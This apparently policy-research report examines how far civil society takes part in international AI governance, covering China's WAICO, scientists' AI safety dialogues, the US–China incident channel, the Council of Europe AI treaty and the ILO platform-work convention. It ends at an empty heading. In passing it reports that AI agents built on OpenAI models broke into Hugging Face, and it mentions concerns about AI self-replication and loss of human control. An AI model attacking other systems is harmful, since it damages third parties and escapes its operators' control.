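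Access would matter most in the work on technical standards. WAICO is supposed to harmonise these standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. A working group drafting a standard for facial recognition, for example, might have to decide how often a system sold to police may misidentify dark-skinned women. A civil society group that has documented wrongful arrests would have useful evidence, but under the published arrangements it would have to persuade a member government to present it.

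### What China's plans say about non-state participants

China set out its position in two earlier documents. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Li released the Global AI Governance Action Plan when he proposed WAICO in July 2025.

The 2023 initiative calls for "active involvement from multiple stakeholders", with full respect for differences between countries' policies and practices. But it does not say which non-state groups this includes, and the condition lets each government decide how far to involve them at home. The initiative is much more specific about states, which it says should have equal rights to develop and use AI whatever their size, strength or social system. It also says that companies providing AI abroad should respect the other country's sovereignty and obey its laws.

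The 2025 plan names more participants, calling on governments, international organisations, companies, research institutions, civil organisations and individuals to work together, mainly on building digital infrastructure and applying AI. The last of its 13 points supports governance platforms open to different kinds of participants but focuses on exchanges between AI companies. Neither document gives civil society a vote, a seat or a right to comment on drafts.

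Both documents favour a central role for the UN. The plan supports the AI Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, while the initiative called for states to discuss creating an international AI governance institution within the UN framework. WAICO, however, operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). China could reply that WAICO is not that institution. Officials quoted in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) describe it as a platform for exchange and cooperation that supports the UN and places no unnecessary restrictions on its members' AI development. That would make WAICO less of a rival to the UN, but also less useful to anyone who wants binding limits on AI.

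In the model China prefers, an organisation's views reach an international forum through its government. A Brazilian union that wants WAICO to discuss the firing of workers by algorithm can lobby ministers, brief the press and campaign against the government at the next election. A union in Belarus could ask its ministry, but could do little if the ministry refused. A multistakeholder forum would let both unions speak for themselves, though they might not get a vote.

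### The argument from sovereign equality

China's case for state-led governance starts from a real imbalance in which countries take part in AI governance. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found that seven countries took part in all of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. WAICO is open to countries that the British government did not invite to the Bletchley Park summit.

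Open multistakeholder forums can also perpetuate inequality, since visa rules and travel costs make it harder for an NGO in Lusaka to attend than for one in London. A government such as Zambia's, a founding member of WAICO, may reasonably think it speaks for more Zambians than any foreign NGO does.

China's plans for WAICO prioritise training, joint research and access to AI services. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), an article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries. Governments had ranked capacity-building first in the AI Dialogue's consultations, so China is answering a request that many of them have made.

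Equality between governments does not require keeping civil society out. The AI Dialogue gives every UN member equal standing and still has a multistakeholder plenary, under a resolution that China accepted. An NGO that speaks there does not reduce Zambia's right to decide. A government can also have equal standing without representing the people its police watch with AI cameras.

At the Shanghai conference, António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI. WAICO partly addresses the concern about countries. Civil society groups could help address the concern about companies by scrutinising what companies tell governments, but the agreement does not give them that role.

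### How China regulates associations

Chinese organisations that might take part in such forums have already passed through domestic controls. The main rules for associations date from 1998, and the government amended them in 2016. An association normally needs a sponsor, usually a state body in the same field, before civil affairs officials will register it. The officials can refuse registration if a similar association already exists in the same area. Separate rules cover foundations and private service organisations.

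A Chinese law passed in 2016 put foreign NGOs under police supervision when it took effect in 2017. Groups from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan count as foreign under the law.

| | Domestic association | Foreign NGO with an office | Foreign NGO without an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Civil affairs officials register it | Police register it | A Chinese partner files the activity with police, normally 15 days ahead |
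| Sponsor or partner | Usually a state body in its field | A state body in its field | A state body, public institution or registered Chinese organisation |
| Continuing control | Annual checks and reports | Yearly plan and report | Activity lasts up to a year, with a report afterwards |
| Important limits | Officials may refuse a second, similar group | No political activity or local fundraising | No political activity or local fundraising |

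Since the 2010s, policy has allowed some trade associations, scientific bodies, charities and community groups to register without a sponsor. An association for AI safety research might qualify as a scientific body. One that campaigned against police surveillance would probably need a sponsor, and few state bodies would want to be responsible for it.

The Communist Party's constitution also requires organisations with at least three full Party members to form a Party branch. A branch gives the Party a presence inside groups that describe themselves as non-governmental, though it does not dictate everything they do.

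Some groups register as companies because they can't find a sponsor, but officials can then revoke their business licences. The Unirule Institute of Economics, an independent think tank in Beijing that promoted market reform, operated through a company. Officials revoked the company's licence in 2018, and the institute announced its closure in 2019.

Chinese groups can still work independently within limits. Friends of Nature, an environmental group, has taken polluters to court under a law that lets registered organisations sue in the public interest, so registration does not make a group a government-organised NGO. Its work suggests that officials tolerate more pressure on companies than on national leaders or the security services. But Chinese groups that would criticise the state's own use of AI may never reach an international forum, and China uses its seat on the UN's NGO Committee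 to question foreign groups.

The foreign NGO law could also affect the Shanghai conference. A Kenyan digital rights group without a Chinese office, for example, would need a university or another eligible partner to organise a workshop nearby. That partner would share the risk if the discussion turned to surveillance in Xinjiang. The law is less clear about a foreign researcher who is only invited to speak on someone else's panel.

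### Who speaks at the World AI Conference

The 2026 conference had 1,568 expert participants, including 432 foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The conference also drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. The city government says the remaining guests came from industry, academia and research institutions, and does not list civil society separately.

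More than 400,000 people visited the conference site, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), but the conference is a trade fair as well as a diplomatic meeting. Its outcome documents included action plans on AI cooperation and on ethical governance. The attendance figure doesn't show who commented on those plans before publication.

Concordia AI, which Brian Tse founded in Beijing in 2020, is the clearest example of a safety group with a regular place at the conference. It ran forums on AI safety there in 2024 and 2025. It calls itself an independent social enterprise and says that no government or political group funds it or is affiliated with it. It was also on the guest list at Bletchley Park, under academia and civil society.

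This is Concordia's statement about itself, so it is only modest evidence. Concordia also works with state-backed institutions, and in 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Such collaboration does not prove that the state controls Concordia, since a safety group in China would achieve little without access to the laboratories. But Concordia's public work concentrates on dangerous capabilities and how developers manage them, and largely avoids censorship and police surveillance. Concordia probably chooses its research independently, but its choice of subjects has not seriously tested that independence.

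State links are much clearer for two other organisations:

- The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris summit in February 2025, serves as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members are mainly state universities, state research bodies and state-backed laboratories. Its experts can disagree with each other and with officials, but it does not fit this report's definition of civil society.
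- The China Association for Science and Technology, a co-host of the 2025 conference, represents scientists under the Communist Party's leadership. It also has UN consultative status, so in New York it counts as an NGO.

Academics are harder to classify because independence varies between individuals. At one of the 2026 conference's more than 140 forums, Fudan University published an index that rates AI governance from the perspective of the Global South. Fudan's vice president, Chen Zhimin, said the university's reports would present "the perspective and stands of China and the Global South", according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*, a Chinese state television report. Fudan is a state university, and Chen openly described part of its work as advocacy for a national position. A Fudan computer scientist who reports that a Chinese model fails a safety test may still be doing independent research.

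Companies have their own commercial interests, which make them independent of the state on some subjects and often lead them to argue with regulators. A Chinese developer may oppose an expensive testing requirement, but it needs official approval to offer a chatbot to the public, so it has a strong reason not to criticise censorship.

Foreign speakers face fewer risks at home than Chinese speakers do, and some are very prominent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, used his 2025 speech to call for international cooperation to stop AI from taking control away from people. He clearly does not represent the Chinese state. But the organisers choose the speakers, and a host can more easily accept a general warning about AI than a complaint about one of its police forces. China announced sanctions against Human Rights Watch and Freedom House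 in 2019, so either group seems very unlikely to receive the same platform.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some of the most influential scientists at the conference also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers to agree on public statements about the most serious AI risks. Participants have included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from Western universities, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan from Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings with local partners.

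The participants speak for themselves, so they can accept wording their governments could not. They are mostly senior academics, with few representatives of workers or people harmed by AI systems. Some have official connections. Xue has chaired a government-appointed expert committee on AI governance, and Fu Ying, who has taken part, is a former vice foreign minister. These connections make officials in Beijing more likely to read a statement, but they also mean the Chinese participants are not outsiders in the way a campaign group would be.

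Each of the four meetings from 2023 to 2025 produced a statement. The table compares a main request from each statement with the closest government action that followed.

| Meeting | Request | Closest later action | Another likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Register powerful models; spend at least a third of AI research funding on safety and governance | EU law made developers notify regulators about the most capable models | EU lawmakers were already debating special duties for these models |
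| Beijing, March 2024 | Set red lines, for example against AI copying or improving itself without human approval | Ministers in Seoul promised to identify when risks become severe | Some companies had already published similar thresholds |
| Venice, September 2024 | Have national authorities share incident reports and prepare for emergencies | The United States and China agreed in 2026 to create an incident channel | OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026 |
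| Shanghai, July 2025 | Make developers show that systems are safe before deployment; agree on red lines that others can verify | The United States expects to exchange testing methods with China | Both countries already tested advanced models |

No government is known to have adopted the one-third spending target, the most distinctive of these requests. The matches that do exist are general, and each has a plausible explanation that does not involve the scientists.

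The Venice request is the most interesting match. Scientists asked for incident reporting almost two years before agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two governments agreed to the channel only after the attack. The scientists may have made the idea familiar to officials who needed it in a hurry, but showing this would require a negotiator's testimony or an internal paper that cites the statement.

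### The US–China AI dialogue

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the incident channel at their summit in September 2026, as part of what the United States calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The dialogue is between governments, so officials can promise to warn each other about an accident, which participants in the scientists' meetings cannot do. The announced arrangement gives civil society no role.

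The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). As of 11 November, there was no public report that it had met. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue, but he still spoke of what he expected it to do, in remarks carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Officials may have talked privately, since *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) refers to the November meeting as the "next exchange". The two governments had also held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden.

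Bessent expects the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Both subjects overlap with the scientists' 2025 statement. That statement and its signatories are public, but outsiders can't check what either government proposes in the official talks.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because an incident report might reveal a weakness in a hospital network or a power grid, and publishing it at once could invite another attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information. The governments could still publish how many warnings they exchanged, or the rules for deciding when to send one, without describing individual incidents.

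Civil society's best opportunity is probably in domestic law. Triolo said both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. American groups can lobby Congress about what companies must report and campaign publicly if a bill is too weak. Chinese officials often publish draft rules for comment, so scholars, companies and safety groups such as Concordia can suggest changes. But a Chinese group's registration, sponsor or business licence gives it reason to avoid subjects such as extending the reporting duty to failures in police systems.

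## The Council of Europe's AI treaty as a comparison

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated an AI treaty from 2022 to 2024 without China or Russia. China has never been a member, and the Council expelled Russia in March 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Most of the participating governments were democracies. If authoritarian governments are the main reason civil society has so little say in AI forums, this negotiation should have been much more open than the others. The comparison is imperfect because Türkiye and Azerbaijan, both electoral autocracies, are also members.

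### Who sat on the committee

The terms of reference in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021) gave each member state one vote. Everyone else attended as a "participant" or an "observer", without a vote. The participants included the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and the Conference of INGOs, which represents NGOs within the Council. The Conference therefore had the same formal standing as the United States. The observers included Israel and 21 civil society, business and academic organisations, among them Human Rights Watch, AlgorithmWatch and the International Chamber of Commerce.

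Observers could attend meetings, join discussions and comment on drafts, according to Ki and colleagues. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found from interviews with people involved that a new organisation needed the consensus of the member states to join. That is about as strict as the Global Mechanism's rule, but a consensus rule excludes few organisations when no government wants to use it, and the committee admitted all six candidates it heard in September 2022 and January 2023. The Istanbul Bar Association was also an observer, so Türkiye's membership had not kept out a Turkish lawyers' group.

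An earlier committee had done preparatory work from 2019 to 2021, while Russia was still a member of the Council of Europe. NGOs could take part in its working groups as well as its main meetings. The committee produced a feasibility study and a list of possible elements for a treaty, but not the treaty itself.

### Closing the drafting group

At the new committee's second meeting, in September 2022, some delegations asked for a smaller drafting group and wanted to describe the draft publicly only after agreeing on its main elements. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session doesn't name those delegations, but it records a decision to create a drafting group of "potential Parties" to the treaty. This excluded all NGOs and companies, because they can't ratify a treaty. The United States got a place in the group because it could ratify the treaty, even though it had no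 vote on the committee.

Six observers and participants, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Conference of INGOs, protested in a letter to the committee's Chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, and asked to join the group or at least observe it. At the January 2023 meeting they pressed only to observe, and four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session.

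Schneider replied that involving outsiders in a treaty did not mean opening every discussion to them. He said NGOs had helped prepare the earlier committee's proposals and would have further chances to comment. Observers would attend plenary meetings before and after each drafting session. Everyone in the plenary would receive the new text and the reasons for the changes within a few days of each session.

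The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) records that the committee decided "not to revise" the September decision. At the same meeting, the committee admitted four more observers, including the European consumer organisation BEUC. This allowed more organisations to attend the plenary, though the drafting remained closed to all of them.

The promised arrangement worked less well in practice. Hoxtell found that observers had little time to comment on drafts and often had to repeat their written comments aloud in the plenary so that delegates would acknowledge them. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so an NGO could not send a clause to its own members for review. In Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), published two weeks after the January decision, the signatories had to introduce themselves as observers "not part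 of the drafting group".

Critics also thought the closure broke the committee's own rules. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) called it "at odds" with the terms of reference, and Hoxtell agrees. Their case is stronger on the purpose of the terms than on the wording. The terms direct the committee to strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society", but only "where relevant", and they don't guarantee a seat in any particular meeting.

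### Who asked for it

The United States made the request to keep countries' positions from becoming public, according to a January 2023 report by the news outlet Euractiv quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the committee had taken no formal decision in September. They said the secretariat, under pressure from Washington, had recorded the American proposal in the minutes as a decision because the Council wanted the United States to sign the treaty.

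The claim about the minutes is hard to settle. A Council of Europe report from the committee's leadership in late 2022 already described the closed group "as agreed" in September, but the same officials could have repeated a mistake. By January, the member states knew about the complaint. Only they could vote, and they kept the group closed, so European governments share the responsibility regardless of what happened in September.

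The evidence about the motive is better. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the observers that signed the letter, repeats the account of American pressure in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, but it relies on Euractiv, so this isn't independent confirmation. Officials also told Hoxtell in interviews that positions had been leaking and that a states-only group would be faster and more candid, which suggests a wish for privacy.

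The EU also suggested that the consultation process needed substantial revision, and NGOs objected in a statement published by AlgorithmWatch. None of these accounts reports that Türkiye or Azerbaijan asked for the closure. They may have privately welcomed it, but the United States and the European governments did not need their help to bring it about.

The American position also explains why private negotiations were useful to the United States. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI companies, and US negotiators wanted a treaty that left those companies out. Stating that unpopular position in front of Human Rights Watch, in a negotiation about human rights, would have been awkward.

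### Private companies and national security

The table compares what civil society groups sought with the adopted text, as Hoxtell describes it.

| Subject | What civil society sought | Main resistance | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The same coverage as public bodies | United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom | Full coverage only for public authorities and companies acting for them; each state chooses how to deal with the rest |
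| National security | No blanket exemption | EU and other states | Exempt, on the understanding that states respect international law |
| Unacceptable uses | Explicit bans | Not identified | Governments may impose bans or moratoria |
| Research and development | Clear duties from the design stage | Most governments | A life-cycle approach, with flexible duties |
| Impact assessments | Mandatory assessments | Governments resisted strict rules on research | Required by Article 16 |

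The longest argument was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted them covered unless a state opted out. The United States would accept coverage only if states could opt in, and it won. But the EU secured a requirement that each state explain, when it ratifies, how it will address risks from private companies. More than 90 organisations and academics had signed an open letter asking for equal coverage, according to CAIDP. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly later regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain* reports.

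On national security, the two sides' positions were reversed. US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that a government such as China's could not join while exempting its security services. The EU had just exempted national security from its own AI Act, and the European Commission had no mandate to accept anything else. This time the Americans gave way.

Civil society thus lost both disputes, even though one of the two most powerful delegations supported it in each. In ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), NGOs had also opposed a blanket exemption for national defence. That part of the request had little chance because the Council's founding statute excludes defence from its work.

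Hoxtell credits civil society with three gains: the impact assessments in Article 16, language on environmental assessments in the official commentary, and the wording on international law in the national security exemption. Officials told him that NGOs' arguments had changed some governments' positions. Such testimony is missing for the AI Dialogue and the summits. However, the evidence for each gain comes largely from a single interview.

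The gains look smaller when compared with the earlier drafts. The first draft, which the committee discussed in September 2022, already had a chapter on risk and impact assessment, so NGOs did not introduce the idea during the closed phase. They may have helped to keep it, or to introduce it through the earlier committee's working groups. The draft also listed environmental protection among its principles. The adopted principles omit it, so the sentence in the commentary restores only part of what was lost. The first draft also defined some potentially prohibited practices, including certain kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring. The wording on national security restates duties that governments already had, though it could still help a lawyer argue that the exemption does not allow governments to ignore them.

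Companies were also shut out of the drafting group, but this harmed them less. Hoxtell found that they said little in the negotiation because they expected no new duties from the treaty, and that fewer of them came to the plenaries after the July 2023 draft. Exclusion can do less harm to groups whose interests a powerful delegation is already defending than to groups that have to argue for themselves.

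### The treaty's status

The Council's governments adopted the treaty in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Ukraine and the EU, but not Türkiye or Azerbaijan.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, a Dutch government log of changes to the treaty's status, showed no other ratification as of 1 September. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three will have to come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. The United States did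 more than any other government to narrow the treaty, but it may never be bound by it. Hoxtell thinks US ratification is highly unlikely under President Donald Trump.

The compromise on companies allows different commitments, as two declarations in the Dutch log show. The EU says it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". In EU countries, civil society therefore gets much of the coverage it wanted, but from a law that would have existed without the treaty.

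### Studies across many organisations

One treaty can show that democracies sometimes exclude civil society, but finding out whether they do so less often than authoritarian governments requires comparing many organisations.

The largest such comparison is *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (2014), by the political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Thomas Sommerer, Theresa Squatrito and Christer Jönsson. They examined 298 bodies of 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. For each body, they recorded which non-state actors the rules admitted and how fully those actors could take part. They counted companies and foundations as well as NGOs, so their measure is broader than civil society.

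The study found that organisations had opened up considerably over the sixty years, in every region and subject it covered. Three factors best explained the differences between them. Bodies were more open when governments needed outsiders' expertise or help and when member states were more democratic at home, and less open when governments worried more about their sovereignty. These are average patterns, so a body with mostly democratic members may still be relatively closed. The study also found that earlier researchers had exaggerated the spread of a general norm of participation because they had mostly studied organisations that were already open.

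That study measured formal access. In *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018), Tallberg, Lisa Dellmuth, Hans Agné and Andreas Duit studied influence. They surveyed more than 400 NGOs involved in five international organisations and interviewed officials. They argue that NGOs gain influence by supplying information that officials need and receiving access in return. They tested this explanation against others based on money, international networks and mobilising public opinion, and found support for it.

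The survey relies heavily on NGOs' own view of their influence, and five organisations are too few to isolate the effect of democratic membership. But the argument helps explain what was lost by keeping the drafting group closed. An NGO that can't see which clause is in dispute doesn't know what information would be useful, and may write at length about a point the delegates have already settled.

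In *Why International Organizations Commit to Liberal Norms* (2020), Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren, Sommerer and Squatrito studied policy decisions from 1980 to 2015 and found that organisations with more democratic members made deeper commitments to norms such as human rights and gender equality. This is consistent with the Seoul summit, where the text with more authoritarian signatories lost its reference to democratic values. However, the finding concerns the wording of agreements rather than civil society's access.

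Rana Siu Inboden's *China at the UN* (2021) documents how China has used the UN's NGO Committee to delay human rights groups seeking access. But it studies only one government, so it can't show how much the average organisation restricts access when its members become less democratic.

### What the averages can't settle

Suppose there are 100 organisations, half working on security and half on the environment, and the type of government has no effect on whether they admit NGOs. Governments of all kinds guard their security secrets, so only 20% of the security organisations admit NGOs, compared with 80% of the environmental ones. Authoritarian governments dominate 40 of the security organisations but only 10 of the environmental ones, because security is what they most want from cooperation.

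Of the 50 organisations that authoritarian governments dominate, 16 (32%) admit NGOs, eight on security and eight on the environment. Of the other 50, 34 (68%) do. The gap comes entirely from the difference in subject matter, but a researcher who compared only the totals might attribute it to the authoritarian members.

Tallberg, Sommerer, Squatrito and Jönsson tested several explanations together, which reduces this problem but can't remove it, because two bodies with the same subject may handle material of very different sensitivity. For example, the Council of Europe's treaty is officially about human rights, but one of the two main disputes over it was about national security. The study's data also end in 2010, before much of the recent repression of civil society.

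### Regime type, subject matter and private bargaining

The comparison supports a narrower claim than the one at the start of this section, which is that authoritarian governments matter most when a forum decides which organisations to admit. The Council's committee and the Global Mechanism had similarly strict rules, but Russia used the Global Mechanism's rule to exclude dozens of groups, while nobody blocked the candidates in Strasbourg that way. The closed drafting group treated every NGO alike. Democracies can be selective too, as shown by the American questions on the NGO Committee and, if India counts as a democracy, the exclusions at New Delhi.

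The treaty's subject matter explains its contents better than it explains why governments excluded civil society from the drafting group. Security concerns led to the national security exemption. But governments said they closed the group because their positions were leaking, and they closed it for every article, including those on privacy and equality.

The governments' wish to bargain in private best fits the sequence of events. The Council let NGOs into the working groups while Russia was a member and kept them out of the drafting group after Russia had gone. The United States attended both committees, so its presence alone can't explain the change either. The task, however, had changed from advising on a possible treaty to writing one that would bind the governments negotiating it. This is a single case, and a committee full of authoritarian governments might never have given NGOs the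 access to plenaries and published drafts that they got here.

If the treaty takes effect, its parties will have to write rules for the conference that oversees it, including what NGOs may do there. The conference will review how governments carry out the treaty and consider amendments to it. If the parties admit NGOs to the reviews but not to the talks on amendments, that will suggest they exclude NGOs so they can bargain in private. Excluding NGOs from the reviews as well would show that these mostly democratic governments also dislike being watched when there is nothing to negotiate. A separate Council of Europe (2026) document reports that 24 former observers have already joined the committee that replaced the negotiating body.

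## Bodies in which non-governmental members vote

Since 1919, trade unions and employers have voted on treaties at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets labour standards. Bot Populi calls the ILO the only multilateral institution that gives them a formal role in making international law. It has 187 member states (Co-op News, *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*), including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Belarus. By contrast, the governments that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty kept NGOs out of the drafting.

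Unions belong to civil society and employers do not, so only half of the non-governmental votes at the ILO are civil society votes.

### How the ILO divides its votes

The ILO's 1919 constitution gives every member state four delegates at the yearly International Labour Conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, so a worker delegate may vote against her own government. Adopting a Convention, the ILO's name for a treaty, requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and most other decisions require a simple majority.

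If all 187 states sent full delegations and nobody abstained, there would be 748 votes and a Convention would need 499.

| Who supports the Convention | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All governments, but no workers or employers | 374 | 374 | Fails |
| All governments and workers, but no employers | 561 | 187 | Passes |
| All workers and two-thirds of governments, but no employers | about 436 | about 312 | Fails |
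| All workers and employers, and a third of governments | about 499 | about 249 | Passes, just |

Neither employers nor workers can block a Convention alone, but either group can if one government in six joins it.

Delegates can also defeat a Convention by abstaining, because a vote is void unless the votes cast total at least half the number of delegates attending. In 2005 a Convention on work in fishing won 288 votes, with eight against and 139 abstentions. Brightmine's *International* reports that the employers' group abstained, partly because it feared that few countries would ratify. ICSF (2021), an organisation that supports fishworkers, says the vote fell short of a quorum of 297. The votes for and against totalled 296, so this explanation fits the numbers better than Brightmine's, which is that the text missed a two-thirds majority of 290. Brightmine's figure counts abstentions as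 votes. Two years later, after more talks with employers, the Conference adopted a fishing Convention by 437 votes to two, according to ITF's *ILO Fisheries vote ‘a victory for embattled crews’*.

### When a government controls its unions

Governments nominate all four delegates, but must choose the worker and employer delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, "if such organisations exist". A rival union that thinks its government has broken this rule can object to the Conference's Credentials Committee, which has one member from each of the three groups. The Conference can then refuse to admit the delegate, but only if two-thirds of the votes cast support refusal.

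In the late 1930s the head of the International Federation of Trade Unions objected to the worker delegates of Bulgaria and Greece, arguing that their governments had set up and supervised the organisations the delegates claimed to represent. Greece had been a dictatorship since 1936, but the committee held that both objections were "devoid of substance".

Belarus is a current example. In 2025 the Credentials Committee questioned the credentials of the pro-government Federation of Trade Unions of Belarus, according to Salidarnast (2025), a Belarusian outlet sympathetic to the independent unions. The opposition site Charter 97 reported in *Lukashenko's Henchmen Lost In Geneva With A Crushing Score* that another Conference committee expressed serious doubts about the federation's independence. In a statement published by EEAS, the EU urged Belarus to nominate delegates in agreement with "genuine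 and independent" organisations. A year later the delegation's legitimacy was still in dispute, according to IndustriALL's *ILO Platform Workers Convention 2026 Explained* (2026).

If a challenge succeeds and the Conference refuses to admit a country's worker delegate, that country's employer delegate may still speak but loses the right to vote, while the government keeps both of its votes.

Control over unions and employers also makes it easier for governments to block a treaty. If every delegate voted, 125 governments could defeat a Convention using only their own votes, but 63 would be enough if each controlled all four of its country's delegates. Some votes that formally belong to civil society are therefore extra votes for authoritarian governments. This is a more serious version of the problem that government-organised NGOs cause at the UN.

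Unions abroad can act for unions that can't speak freely. Any delegate may file a complaint that can lead to a Commission of Inquiry, and worker delegates filed one against Belarus in 2003. The commission reported in 2004. More than twenty years later, the EU was still calling on Belarus to carry out the commission's recommendations.

### The negotiation on platform work

Platform workers find jobs such as food delivery, taxi driving or data labelling through an app, which may also set their pay, rate them and suspend their accounts. In 2022 an ILO meeting of experts on platform work ended without formal conclusions, according to Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*. In March 2023 the Governing Body put a possible treaty on the Conference's agenda, despite what Labour Review calls "fierce employer opposition". The Governing Body has 28 government members, 14 employers and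 14 workers, according to the ILO constitution (ILO 2015). If every member voted, the workers would have needed only 15 governments to outvote everyone else.

At the 2025 Conference, delegates voted by 1,480 to 1,064 to aim for a binding Convention and a non-binding Recommendation, according to CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making*. The totals are high because ILO committees weight votes so that governments, employers and workers each have a third. If every worker voted in favour, every employer voted against and nobody abstained, about three-quarters of the governments' weighted votes were in favour.

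The same division in a full Conference, where governments have half the votes, would give about 62%, short of the two-thirds needed to adopt a treaty. This estimate assumes that both groups voted as blocs, but it suggests why the workers needed a text that employers could accept. They had little time to find one. The 2025 session agreed on only around 15% of the text, according to the World Employment Confederation's *International Labour Conference 2025*.

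The International Trade Union Confederation had asked the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano to write a model treaty to support the negotiation. De Stefano says in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) that his model treaty provided for collective bargaining over automated systems and for impact assessments. He also discloses that he assisted the Workers' Group, and stresses that the proposals were his own. The adopted text is more modest. The table compares it with the draft that delegates began with, based on Labour Review's description of the changes.

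| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Information about automated systems (Article 13) | Largely the same | Platforms must tell workers and their representatives about systems that monitor, evaluate or make decisions about work |
| Basic labour rights (Article 14) | Platforms must not infringe freedom of association and related rights | Governments must take "appropriate measures" to ensure responsible use |
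| Automated decisions (Article 15) | Human review, with a role for workers' representatives | A written explanation or a review at the worker's request, with "appropriate human involvement" |
| Employment status (Article 9) | Guided "primarily" by the facts | Guided "mainly" by the facts, "among other elements" |
| Business secrets (Article 24) | No such protection | Governments must protect platforms' commercially sensitive information |

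Suppose an app suspends a driver because its software flagged his trips as fraudulent. He can ask for a review, which De Stefano argues must be done by a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. Bot Populi warns that a narrow reading would let someone approve the software's decision without examining it. De Stefano's reading fits the word "review" better, but the phrase "appropriate human involvement" leaves room for a reluctant government to require less.

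Labour Review counts Articles 14 and 15 as losses for workers. Employers were fairly content with the treaty as a whole. The president of the recruitment industry's global body said it could be "reasonably satisfied", according to the World Employment Confederation's *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* reports that the head of the International Organisation of Employers welcomed that the treaty leaves each country free to determine employment status.

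De Stefano also writes that the employers' and workers' spokespersons reached these compromises by negotiating Articles 14, 15 and 17 in private, with the committee's Chair present. Article 17 covers unfair suspension and dismissal. Governments had fewer opportunities than usual to put their views on record. The two non-governmental groups, both with votes, excluded governments much as governments in Strasbourg had excluded NGOs in order to bargain in private.

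On 12 June 2026 the Conference adopted the Convention by 406 votes to eight, with 36 abstentions. Adoption required 276 of the 414 votes cast for or against. These figures count delegates, not countries. Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that China's government voted in favour and those of the United States and New Zealand voted against. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists Oman, a closed autocracy, among the supporters and the United Kingdom, Argentina and Chile among those abstaining. Bot Populi says that Australia and Japan also abstained, but Human Rights Watch lists Australia as voting in favour and Reuters reports that Japan did too, so both countries' positions need checking against the ILO's roll call. Whichever account is right, the governments known to have opposed the treaty were democracies.

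### What the unions' votes achieved

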